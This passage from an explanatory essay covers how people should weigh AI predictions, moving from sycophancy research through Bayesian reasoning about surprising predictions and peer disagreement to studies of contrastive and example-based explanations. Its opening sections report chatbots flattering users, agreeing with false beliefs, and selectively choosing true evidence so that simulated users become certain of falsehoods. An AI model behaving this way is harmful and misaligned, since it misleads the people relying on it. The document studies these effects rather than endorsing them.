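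A rate of one half is realistic for some chatbots. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with a false belief 64% of the time on average. Newer models vary widely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models exam questions along with a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer and was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%.

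When a suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. A model that rarely defers to its user may therefore resist suggestions in general rather than simply judge them better, and its agreement is more informative partly because it rejects most of what people tell it. Shapira and colleagues also found that models deferred about as much when told that the user would never see the answer. They conclude that the models give too much weight to unsupported claims regardless of audience, though the cause hardly matters to a user trying to judge the model.

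A model's agreement also depends on how the user phrases the question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and tried each question with both options. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average. Many newer models agreed more when the user plainly stated a preference, even though they agreed less when the question ended in "right?", which looks like resistance to flattery. With GPT-5.6 Luna, "I've settled on it" raised agreement by 48 points and "right?" lowered it by 28. These decisions had no correct answers, so the experiment measured only agreement.

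Users don't seem to discount for any of this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not. Those it affirmed became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and they trusted the chatbot more. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated flattering and unflattering replies as about equally objective. The paper also found that 11 models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. Those models included GPT-4o, from 2024, but the results from Parikh and Shapira and colleagues show that newer models still give in to users. Some users do notice the flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people complained that feedback from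 a chatbot that would validate any position was meaningless.

Knowing that a chatbot may be flattering them does not fully protect users from being misled. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who reason perfectly from what they are given. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated an opinion, the chatbot picked a piece of evidence to mention, and the user updated their belief. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, half of the unsuspecting users became at least 99% certain of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not prevent it, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them did much better. However, when it flattered them between 10% and 50% of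 the time, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot; heavier flattery was easier to detect.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule about three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three had to be even. Most people in tasks like this suspect something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and an example like 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule. Among people who got examples from GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random sequences of even numbers. The chatbot's examples could all be true and still teach the user nothing, because the user's guess had influenced which ones it chose.

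### One surprising prediction

People can learn about a model from how often its predictions match their expectations over many cases. A single prediction can also change what someone should think of the model, and it should change their view of the case too.

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting. The officer doesn't know the model well and thinks it equally likely to be 90% accurate or 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin flip. Either way, its accuracy is the same for people who default and people who repay. The model then predicts default.

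Imagine 1,000 situations like this one, 500 with each kind of model. Of the 500 applicants assessed by the 90% model, 50 will default, and the model predicts default for 45 of them. It also wrongly predicts default for 45 of the 450 who will repay. The coin-like model predicts default for half of everybody. These are all the cases in which the officer would see a prediction of default:

| | 90% accurate model | 50% accurate model | Total |
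|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant defaults | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Applicant repays | 45 | 225 | 270 |
| Total | 90 | 250 | 340 |

The applicant defaults in 70 of the 340 cases, so the officer's estimate of the chance of default should rise from 10% to about 21%. The better model made the prediction in 90 of them, so the officer's estimate of the chance that this is the better model should fall from 50% to about 26%. The officer should become both more worried about the applicant and more doubtful about the model.

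If the model had predicted repayment, the officer's belief that it was the better model would have risen to 62%. An officer who thought default and repayment equally likely would have learned nothing about the model from either prediction, much as a person with 50% accuracy learns nothing about a model from agreeing with it.

The table also shows how an officer's confidence should change once the outcome is known. If the applicant defaults, 45 of the 70 remaining cases involve the better model, so confidence that this is the better model should rise to 64%. If the applicant repays, it should fall to 17%. An officer who remembers only that the model made an odd prediction in March, and never checks the outcome in December, can't make this update.

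### Counting the surprise twice

The officer should put the chance of default at 21%. It is easy to get a lower figure by first reducing belief in the better model to 26% because of the odd prediction, and then using that lower trust to interpret the same prediction. The model's expected accuracy would then be 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.5, or about 61%, and applying this to the original 10% would give a chance of default of about 15%.

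The 26% already takes the prediction into account, so the officer has mistakenly counted the surprise twice, once to discredit the model and again to discount its prediction. The lower figure is right for the next applicant, but not for this one.

Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They use it to explain why people who disagree about a subject such as climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts are credible.

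Judging a source by whether it says what you expected may also help to explain an experiment on attitudes to the death penalty. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side thought the study that fitted its view was better done and more convincing, and afterwards the students reported that their views had become more extreme.

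Rating the unexpected study lower can be rational, for the same reason that the loan officer should trust the model less. Holding a more extreme belief after reading both studies is harder to defend. If a reader trusts two studies equally beforehand and they reach opposite conclusions, they should cancel out. In the loan officer's case, if one model predicts default and a separate model predicts repayment, the chance of default should stay at 10%. An officer who first adjusts their trust in each model, and then updates on the predictions, ends at about 5%. A colleague who started at 90% and made the same mistake would end at about 95%. Lord, Ross and Lepper similarly accepted that people may doubt evidence that conflicts with a well-founded belief, but objected to then using that evidence to strengthen the belief.

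Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists also judge reports to be of higher quality when the results agree with their beliefs. This held for graduate students in the sciences and for researchers on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. The effect was larger for overall judgments of a report than for judgments of specific points, such as how well the researchers had randomised. Koehler argued that a Bayesian could defend the pattern, but he also gave reasons for scientists not to work this way. One obvious reason is that scientists who mark down every surprising result will be slow to notice when their field is wrong.

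### What would a bad model have predicted?

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares philosophers' two best-known formal models of how to judge a source whose reliability is unknown. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, giving a positive report with some fixed probability a. In Olsson's model, a source can have any accuracy from 100% to zero. A source with zero accuracy is always wrong, so its reports are evidence for the opposite.

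For the Bovens and Hartmann model, let h be the probability of default beforehand and t the probability that the source is reliable. After a report of default:

probability that the source is reliable = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

With h = 0.1, t = 0.5 and a = 0.5, trust falls from 50% to 17%, while the chance of default rises from 10% to 25%. But the result depends heavily on a. If an unreliable model would predict default only 5% of the time, the same prediction raises trust to 67% and the chance of default to 70%. An unreliable model that nearly always predicts repayment would rarely flag this applicant, so the flag suggests that the model is reliable. People who distrust a prediction because it is unusual should ask whether an unreliable model would have been likely to make it.

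A surprising prediction can also gain support when independent sources agree on it. *Testimony* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) discusses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a likely one. If an unreliable model would predict default half the time, trust in the first model falls from 50% to 17% after it predicts default, then recovers to 33% when a second independent model predicts the same, and to 50% with a third. Madsen tested whether people's trust follows this U-shaped path. Participants did lower their trust in a source after one unlikely report and raise it as others agreed, and they lowered it again on learning that the sources shared a background. A lender that buys three models trained on the same data should likewise give their agreement less weight than agreement among independent models.

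People also revise their trust after a single claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants rated a person's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading one of that person's claims. Expected claims, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is good for a cough, raised the rating by about half a point in two experiments. Unexpected claims, such as that valium is good for a cough, lowered it by 1.1 points in the first experiment. In the second, the drop was only 0.2 points, and the data were inconclusive about whether there was any effect. Some sources seemed so unreliable that people believed a claim less after hearing it from them, which fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's.

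This kind of updating may not make people more accurate. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents who received ten reports about one claim from one source and never learned whether the claim was true. Agents who revised their trust after each report did no better overall than agents who kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Neither kind could recognise a source that was consistently wrong, because an agent who begins with some trust in a source finds its reports convincing and then trusts the source more. Knowing how often such claims are true made the agents' trust more realistic but improved their accuracy only a little.

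The revising agents also made the subtler mistake of storing one number for the claim and one for the source, but not how the two were connected. The loan officer's 64% and 17% show that this connection matters. A perfect reasoner would recalculate everything after each report, but nobody does this.

A director has more information than these agents, because she forms a separate expectation for each application. But the simulations are a good reason to prefer real outcomes over expectations wherever outcomes exist, even if there are only a few dozen.

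### Disagreeing with an equal or a better

So far the 10% has been a fixed starting point. But if the officer got it by reading the file, and the model's prediction suggests that the officer read the file badly, it seems unfair to use the 10% as evidence against the model. Philosophers have debated the same problem in cases where two people disagree.

Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people's confidence after a disagreement should match how likely they would have thought themselves to be right, before considering the case, if they had known that such a disagreement would come up. If a director is right 80% of the time and a model 90%, with independent errors, only the director is right in 8% of cases and only the model in 18%. The director should therefore expect to be right in 8 of every 26 disagreements, or about 31%, however convincing the argument for the waiting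 list feels.

Christensen similarly argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) and later papers that a person should assess an adviser without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any critic by saying the critic's answer is wrong. Elga adds that someone who favoured their own verdict in every disagreement would eventually conclude that they were the better judge, with only a list of disagreements as evidence.

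This restricts the agreement calculation without ruling it out. The calculation took the person's 80% as given, and that figure has to come from evidence other than the disagreements themselves, such as past outcomes. Suppose instead that the director and the model are each equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. One disagreement then lowers the chance that the model is 90% accurate from 50% to 40%, and lowers the chance that the director is 90% accurate by the same amount.

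It also changes the loan example. If 10% is the share of the lender's applicants who default, it doesn't depend on the officer's reading of the file, and the results of 21% and 26% stand. But suppose the officer reached 10% by reading the file, and 20% of the applicants this officer rated at 10% in the past defaulted. Elga and Christensen would want the officer to start from 20%. The model's prediction then raises the chance of default to 37%, and belief in the better model falls only to 34%.

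In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out in their heads what each person owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should be confident until they have checked. But if one had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably dismiss that answer because a share can't exceed the total. That reason doesn't depend on what either of them calculated.

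Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that requiring two equally capable people who disagree to meet in the middle gives too little weight to the evidence about the case. Suppose one has read a file correctly and the other has misread it. The one who read it correctly would have to move as far as the one who misread it, although the file hasn't changed. Kelly thinks the reasonable view depends on both the file and the disagreement, so the person who read the file correctly may move less.

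The colleague who misread the file also feels entitled to adjust their view less. So although Kelly's view may be right about who was justified, it gives a director little help in deciding what to do at the time. Elga's question has a usable answer when both the model and the director have track records. Kelly's point has more force when those records are thin or come from a different kind of case, as when a model tested on city families is used in a village.

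### When several outcomes seemed reasonable

People often don't expect one particular outcome. The director might say beforehand that Wait list or Priority accept would be reasonable but Reject would not, and put the chances at 50%, 45% and 5%. Suppose the model is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time with its errors split evenly between the other two classes, or a useless one that picks a class at random:

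| Prediction | Director's probability beforehand | Belief in the good model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wait list | 50% | 59% |
| Priority accept | 45% | 56% |
| Reject | 5% | 22% |

A prediction of Priority accept should raise the director's trust in the model slightly, almost as much as Wait list would have, even though it wasn't the outcome the director thought most likely. With three classes and these assumptions, a prediction lowers trust only if the director gave it less than a one-in-three chance. A director who considered both outcomes reasonable beforehand is being inconsistent if they then call the model unreliable for predicting the less likely one. The prediction should also raise the director's estimate of the family's chance of a priority place from 45% to 72%.

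Elga and Christensen would add that the director has already admitted that the case for the waiting list is weak, and so has little to weigh against a model with a good record. For Kelly, the right response depends on whether the file left both outcomes open. If it clearly supported a priority place, the director was wrong to think the waiting list equally reasonable and should revise that view more than the model's record alone would require.

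A prediction outside the range is not always like the $450 share. If the model predicts Reject for a child in good health, the director can dismiss it, because the nursery rejects children only for poor health, and that rule doesn't depend on how anyone judges this family. But if the child's health is poor and the director ruled out Reject because no family needed the place more, the range depends on the disputed reasoning. That reasoning may be a good argument that the family deserves the place, but it isn't evidence that the model's prediction is wrong.

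## What should an explanation say when the prediction is unexpected?

A nursery director who expected the waiting list but sees the AI predict "Priority accept" will probably ask why. In everyday conversation, that question usually means "why did this happen instead of what I expected?" A contrastive explanation answers it by pointing to the difference between what happened and the alternative the person had in mind. Philosophers call that alternative the foil.

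People rarely mention the foil. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) illustrates this problem, which Lipton raised in 1990, with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" Somebody who asks it may want to know why she didn't leave the door closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why nobody else opened the door. The director who asks why a family got priority could likewise be comparing priority with the waiting list, or this family with another in worse housing that didn't get priority, and each comparison needs a different answer.

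When a "why" question leaves out the alternative the questioner had in mind (the foil), listeners usually guess it. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), people inferred the foil from what the questioner had probably expected, and the best predictor of their choice was how expected each alternative seemed in hindsight. Anyone explaining a prediction therefore has to know or guess what the other person expected.

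### Unexpected labels on a text

Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, tested whether this also holds for AI. They showed 181 participants texts that a classifier had sorted into classes, with an explanation of each result. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the class the classifier chose, while counterfactual ones gave the reasons for that class instead of another. For the example family, a factual explanation would list the childcare, the employment and the child's health. A counterfactual one might add that the model would have predicted the waiting list if the employment had been less demanding.

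The researchers thought factual explanations would suit expected results and counterfactual ones would suit unexpected results. They were right about expected results. When the result was unexpected, neither kind seemed appropriate, although counterfactual explanations contained some of what people needed.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) instead asked people what explanation they wanted. One group chose from a list, and the other answered in their own words. Riveiro's (2024) lecture slides, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, give the choices as a factual explanation, a counterfactual one, a mixture of both, some other information, or no explanation. When the classifier did what people expected, most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one.

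People agreed much less about which explanation they preferred when the result was unexpected. They had no clear favourite when choosing from a list, but when answering freely they slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings led to the result. Because the two ways of asking gave different answers, neither is a firm guide to what a designer should write.

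One reason for the disagreement may be that the unexpected results were mistakes. Riveiro's slides describe the first study's hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions. People who see an obviously wrong label may want to know what went wrong. A nursery director doesn't yet know whether the model is wrong or they are, so a contrastive explanation may be more useful to them. Riveiro also suggests that people may first want to learn how a system works, and only later ask why it gave one answer instead of another.

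*How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, the Jönköping University page for Riveiro's current project, says earlier studies demonstrated that people want an explanation of an unexpected result to address what they expected. These two studies don't support a claim that strong. In the first, explanations that addressed people's expectations did not clearly suit unexpected results, and in the second, people slightly preferred explanations of the mechanism.

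### Finding a conflict in a decision tree

In *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) developed a way to write contrastive explanations without asking people what they expect. They used the nursery data and the data on whether telephone customers leave or stay.

A decision tree makes each prediction by following one path through its questions. For the example family, the nursery tree checks the child's health (average), then the current childcare (good), then the parents' employment (challenging), and stops at Priority accept. It does not check housing or the social situation. A basic explanation lists the cues on the path and the prediction.

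To find out what might surprise a reader, the program looks at one cue at a time and compares how common each class is among children with that cue value and among all children. For the example family's good childcare, it makes these comparisons:

- Priority accept is less common among children with good childcare (11%) than among all children (32%).
- Wait list is more common among children with good childcare (54%) than among all children (34%).
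- Among children with good childcare, Wait list is more common than Priority accept, and more common than any other class.

A person who knew only about the childcare could therefore reasonably expect the waiting list. The tree predicts Priority accept, so the program records a conflict. It also checks whether the cue is on the tree's path, because people may be surprised that a cue they thought important made no difference. There are four types of conflict:

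| What someone might expect from one cue | What the tree does | Nursery example |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted class is unlikely | Predicts it anyway, using the cue | Critical childcare makes Wait list less common (19%, against 34% overall), but the tree predicts Wait list |
| A particular other class is likelier | Predicts a different class, using the cue | Good childcare suggests Wait list, but the tree predicts Priority accept |
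| A particular other class is likelier | Predicts a different class without using the cue | Ordinary employment suggests Wait list (47%, against 19% for Priority accept), but the tree predicts Priority accept from very critical childcare and average health |
| The predicted class is likely | Predicts it without using the cue | Challenging employment suggests Priority accept (46%, against 32% overall), and the tree predicts it from very critical childcare and good health |

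If several cues produce the same type of conflict, the program picks the one with the strongest contrast and fills in a two-part template. For the example family, the director first reads that the data might lead one to expect children with good childcare to be "a great deal more likely" to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54% against 11%). In the second part, which begins with "However", the director reads that, according to what the AI has learned, good childcare almost always goes with a priority place (close to 100%) when the parents' employment is challenging and the child's health is average.

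The phrase "a great deal more likely" comes from Elsaesser and Henrion's 1989 study of the words people use for differences in probability. Their rule for choosing a phrase matched people's usage 72% of the time.

The contrastive explanation differs from the basic one mainly in its first part, which describes another outcome as a sensible guess. The second part gives the same reasons as the basic explanation.

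### What people thought of the explanations

After guessing a family's outcome, participants saw the tree's prediction with a basic and a contrastive explanation side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. Another 42 people did the same for the telephone customers. The 2023 journal article by Maruf and colleagues analyses the same participants in more detail, so its results for this experiment are not a replication.

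| Average rating | Basic, guess matched | Contrastive, guess matched | Basic, guess differed | Contrastive, guess differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery: helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 3.20 | 3.61 | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Nursery: makes me willing to act on the prediction | 3.41 | 3.64 | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Telephone: helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.62 |
| Telephone: makes me willing to act on the prediction | 3.17 | 3.14 | 2.83 | 3.25 |

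Maruf and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are especially valuable when people expected a different prediction. In the nursery data, this is mostly because people who had guessed differently rated the basic explanation lower than others did. They rated the contrastive explanation about the same as others did, or slightly lower. After reading the contrastive explanation, they were about as willing to act (3.40) as people who had guessed the prediction and read the basic explanation (3.41).

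Among participants in the telephone study who had a clear preference, 87% chose the contrastive explanation after an unexpected prediction and 52% after an expected one. For the nursery, the figures were 79% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had guessed the nursery prediction correctly found the contrastive explanation more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory than the basic one, perhaps because it addressed a doubt they didn't have.

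The contrastive explanations were about twice as long as the basic ones (60 words on average, against 29), and people may prefer more detail. Maruf and colleagues point out that length can't fully explain the preference, because people did not prefer every type of contrastive explanation. When the prediction was expected and only the unused cue was surprising, 8 nursery judgements favoured the contrastive version and 6 the basic one. For the telephone data, the basic version led by 20 to 14. People seem to care more about why an outcome differs from their guess than about why a particular cue didn't matter.

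Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, later failed to reproduce the special benefit for people who had expected something else. They asked 40 participants to imagine running a car dealership and to estimate whether an AI would find each of four cars acceptable. Participants then rated three explanations from 1 to 7. Here is what they contained for one car:

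| Explanation | Content | How much people liked it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The AI finds the car acceptable mainly because it has four seats and a medium safety rating | 3.40 |
| Conservative | The same reasons, plus an acknowledgement of the high price and the fact that with two seats the car would be unacceptable | 5.21 |
| Unifying | The same reasons, plus the fact that the AI accepts 85 out of 100 cars with those two features | 5.18 |

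The ratings in the last column are averages over all four cars. People clearly preferred the conservative explanation, which is contrastive, to the simple one. The preference was about as strong whether or not they had correctly predicted the AI's answer, and the conservative explanation's advantages in completeness, understanding and willingness to act were no larger when they had predicted wrongly. However, people's predictions differed from the AI's answer in only 16% of the 160 judgements, or about 25 (the paper also gives the number as 35), so the study could easily have missed a small added benefit in those cases.

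Maruf and colleagues suggest that a contrastive explanation may need to state the expectation it addresses, as the nursery texts did. The unifying explanation contains no contrast, yet it did about as well as the conservative one, so part of the preference in both experiments may also come from having more information of any kind.

People also expected explanations to mention certain cues. At least 75% of participants felt the car's price was missing when an explanation left it out, even though the price wasn't one of the main reasons for the prediction. They rated conservative explanations that lacked an expected cue as less complete (4.84, against 5.76) and liked them less. A director who thinks housing is important may therefore find an explanation unsatisfactory if it doesn't mention housing, even when the tree didn't use it.

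### Finding out what someone expected

The simplest way to learn what someone expected is to ask. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) extends work by Winikoff and colleagues on explanations from software agents that choose actions by reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions. It recommends letting users name the foil, the action they expected, as in "Why did you do X instead of F?" Naming a foil also keeps the answer short, since the typical contrastive explanation did not grow as the full explanations got longer.

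In a workplace where the director records a first view before seeing the prediction, the program already has the foil. But recording a view takes time on every application, including the many where the director and the model agree and no explanation may be needed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared foils that people entered themselves, foils that a system predicted for them, and foils chosen at random. The researchers expected people to have a better experience when the system predicted the foil than when they had to enter it themselves.

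Another option is to let people choose which question the explanation answers. In a second experiment in their 2023 article, Maruf and colleagues asked 89 people to imagine being patients whose risk of heart disease an AI had predicted. Participants had to choose at least three of six follow-up questions for each patient. The most popular question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. People chose it in 63 of 89 cases when their goal was to understand the AI, and in 79 when it was to change the prediction. They chose "Why wasn't I given a specific different prediction?" in 48 and 31 cases, respectively. Only 13% of participants' guesses differed from the AI's prediction, so these choices show little about what people ask when they are surprised. A patient also has more reason than a nursery director to ask how to change the result.

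Conversation doesn't remove every misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants read explanations of an AI's score for an applicant called Alex, then tried to use them to predict a second applicant's score. They could later question a conversational system, which gave further explanations but did not point out when what they had read didn't support an earlier conclusion. The nursery texts could lead to a similar mistake. Someone who reads that a child with good childcare is almost certain to get priority may think that good childcare helps, but the tree would predict the waiting list if the same child were in good health.

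Maruf and colleagues infer expectations from data, so they don't need to ask users any questions. But their program infers what somebody could reasonably expect from one cue, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be what the user expects. Surprises are also very common under their definition, with at least one conflict in 78% of the nursery test cases and in all the telephone ones.

The participants' guesses show that contrastive explanations often addressed an expectation participants didn't have. In 184 of the 205 nursery judgements, the contrastive explanation was meant for people who expected a different outcome. But participants failed to guess the prediction in only 67 of the 205, so in at least 117 of the 184 they had expected what the tree predicted. They had also seen the class probabilities beforehand, which probably brought their expectations closer to the data than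 a real director's would be.

Frequencies also can't show an expectation about what a family deserves, such as a director's view that a sick child in great need should come first. The experiment did not test such a case because it included no rejected children.

A program could also model the individual user. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes that AI in the home should keep track of what each user knows and explain only the facts or reasoning steps most likely to surprise that person. Two people who asked about the same event could then get different explanations. It also warns that in medicine or law, explanations may need to be consistent between users or give the system's complete reasoning. The same concern applies to a nursery, where two staff members may have to defend one decision to the same parents.

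Riveiro's slides list plans to predict the foil from eye movements, and the Jönköping project will test tailored explanations with clinicians and teachers. Language models may be a poor way to guess the foil a person has in mind, because in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* they did not choose foils as people do. The models differed from one another, and their choices didn't consistently fit their own judgements of what was expected. The same paper raises the possibility that human explainers favour foils for which they have a good answer, and a system that did this could give a convincing answer to a question the user had not asked.

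### When the model is wrong

An explanation that addresses someone's surprise may persuade them to drop a correct objection. Studies of trust give some support to this worry. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), moderately detailed explanations raised trust when a system's decision violated people's expectations, but had little effect when it met them. The contrastive explanations in the study of software agents increased both trust and confidence that the system was correct. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs.

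Suppose the director initially disagrees with the model about 30 applications, and more persuasive explanations lead the director to switch to the model's prediction on six more of them, whether or not the model is right. If the model is right about 20 of the 30, then on average four of those switches correct a mistake and two introduce one. If it is right about only 10, on average two correct a mistake and four introduce one. The director could report the same increase in willingness to act in both cases. Maruf and colleagues measured willingness without comparing correct and incorrect predictions, so we can't tell from their ratings which of these happened.

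Their template also always states the reader's likely expectation and then rejects it in favor of the model's prediction, with no version for cases where the expectation is the better guess. All five sample explanations for the telephone data call the prediction almost certain, although that tree was wrong on a fifth of its test cases. Some branches may be far more reliable than others, but participants learned only the tree's overall accuracy.

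The figure of 85 out of 100 cars in the 2024 experiment is even less informative about accuracy. It counts how often the AI accepts cars with the same features, and an AI that was consistently wrong about such cars could have a figure just as high. Participants were still more willing to act after reading unifying explanations than after reading simple ones (5.59 versus 5.13).

A smooth explanation can hide odd behavior in the model, as the example family shows. In the tree that Maruf and colleagues printed, the family gets priority with good childcare. If its childcare were only "sufficient", with a grandparent looking after the child instead of a parent, the tree would predict the waiting list. It seems odd that a family should lose priority because its childcare got slightly worse. A reader would not notice this from the contrastive explanation, which compares the family with all children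 who have good childcare. A director who could ask what happens when one cue changes might find it within a minute, and would then have good reason to doubt the prediction.

The same explanation would help a director who had just heard that the parent's new job is ten minutes from home. It lists challenging employment as a reason for the prediction, so the director could see that the prediction depends on an outdated fact. A basic explanation also includes that reason, in half as many words.

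## Do explanations correct a mistaken expectation?

People rated explanations written to address a surprise, but their ratings could not show whether the explanations led to better decisions. Other experiments used cases with known outcomes, and some also recorded what each person thought before seeing the explanation.

### Cue weights and similar cases

Most experiments use one of two kinds of explanation. A feature-based explanation shows how much each cue contributed to the model's prediction. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases with the model's predictions and, often, the true outcomes.

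Suppose a model predicts from a few facts that a truck driver earns less than $50,000 a year. This table puts both explanations of that imaginary prediction side by side:

| Cue | This person | Push on the prediction | Similar person A | Similar person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 46 | +0.07 | 44 | 49 |
| Education | high school | −0.16 | high school | high school |
| Occupation | truck driver | −0.12 | truck driver | truck driver |
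| Hours a week | 50 | +0.09 | 50 | 45 |
| Model's prediction | below $50,000 | | below $50,000 | below $50,000 |
| Actual income | unknown | | above $50,000 | above $50,000 |

A reader with the feature-based explanation sees the "push" column, usually as bars pointing left or right. Positive numbers push towards a high income, so education and occupation outweighed age and hours. The numbers describe the model's reasoning but give no direct evidence that it is correct. A reader with the example-based explanation sees the last two columns instead, which show that the model was wrong about two very similar people. Anyone who expected this driver to earn more than $50,000 then has a good reason to keep that answer.

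If a model is too complicated to read directly, the weights in a feature-based explanation are estimates. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear equation to those predictions, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. Lens-model researchers estimate a person's cue weights in much the same way, but LIME's equation applies only to cases similar to the one being explained.

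### Thinking aloud about incomes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people reason with both kinds of explanation. Half judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, from nine facts about each person, including age, education, occupation and weekly work hours. The others read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had.

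Participants practised on five cases with feedback, then judged 16 more on their own without feedback. They then judged the same 16 in a new order with a model's prediction and an explanation, and said what they were thinking. The explanation was a set of LIME weights for eight cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar people from the model's training data, with the model's predictions for them and the true answers.

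Participants often formed a view from one striking detail. One saw that a person drove a truck, recalled that drivers who haul private goods are well paid for a tough job, and decided to ignore the AI. Another noticed a 55-hour week and immediately chose the higher income "just based on the hours worked per week". Others remembered a similar case from the practice round.

When people had a strong view about a case and the model's prediction matched it, they decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. When their view was weak, they studied the explanation more closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't make sense of it.

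Chen and colleagues identified three routes by which participants overrode the model. Some participants had a strong view of the outcome, like the one who knew about truck drivers. Others disagreed with how the explanation treated particular cues, for instance because they thought age should count for more than education. When the explanation showed similar cases, they might object that a person wasn't comparable. In the third route, participants noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as that the model had been wrong about both similar people or had weighted gender heavily.

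### What happened to the first answers

In the income task, participants were right 61.1% of the time on their own, 60.6% with feature weights and 71.1% with similar cases. The model was right on 62.5% of the same cases. Splitting the results by whether the model was right shows why feature weights failed to help:

| | Participants' accuracy when the model was right | Participants' accuracy when the model was wrong |
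|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73% | 41% |
| With prediction and feature weights | 86% | 18% |
| With prediction and similar cases | 91% | 38% |

When explanations showed feature weights, participants followed the model's mistakes so often that they lost all the accuracy they had gained from its correct predictions. When explanations showed similar cases, they gained at least as much accuracy from the correct predictions and lost very little from the mistakes. In the profession task, participants were right 60.0% of the time on their own, 64.4% with feature weights and 71.2% with similar cases.

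Because participants had judged every case before, it is also possible to follow what happened to their first answers in the income task:

| First answer | Model | Right in the end, with feature weights | Right in the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 6 of 14 | 9 of 18 |
| wrong | right | 12 of 17 | 12 of 18 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 of 25 | 6 of 21 |
| right | right | 44 of 48 | 47 of 47 |

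With either kind of explanation, people corrected about two-thirds of their mistaken first answers when the model was right. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 43% of the time with feature weights and 50% with similar cases. The gap between the two kinds of explanation was much wider in the profession task, where people kept 7 of 17 right answers with feature weights and 15 of 20 with similar cases.

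In eight income cases, participants gave up a right answer after seeing feature weights. In five of these, they had admitted that their own view was weak. In the other three, they found the weights sensible but had looked at only some of them. In four income cases, participants who saw feature weights also gave up a correct answer that they shared with the model, mainly because they objected to some detail of the explanation, such as the exact size of a weight.

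Much of the advantage of similar cases came from seeing that the model was wrong about both similar people, a sign that its prediction might be wrong too. In the income task, this happened in 13 of the model's 39 wrong predictions and in none of its 65 right ones. Participants ended with the right answer in 11 of those 13 cases. In the other 26 wrong predictions, they were right only four times, no better than with feature weights. In the profession task, they did somewhat better with similar cases even without this sign.

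Feature weights contained a weaker warning of a wrong prediction, which few participants noticed. The bars pointing in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in 20 of the 39 wrong income predictions, compared with 13 of the 65 right ones.

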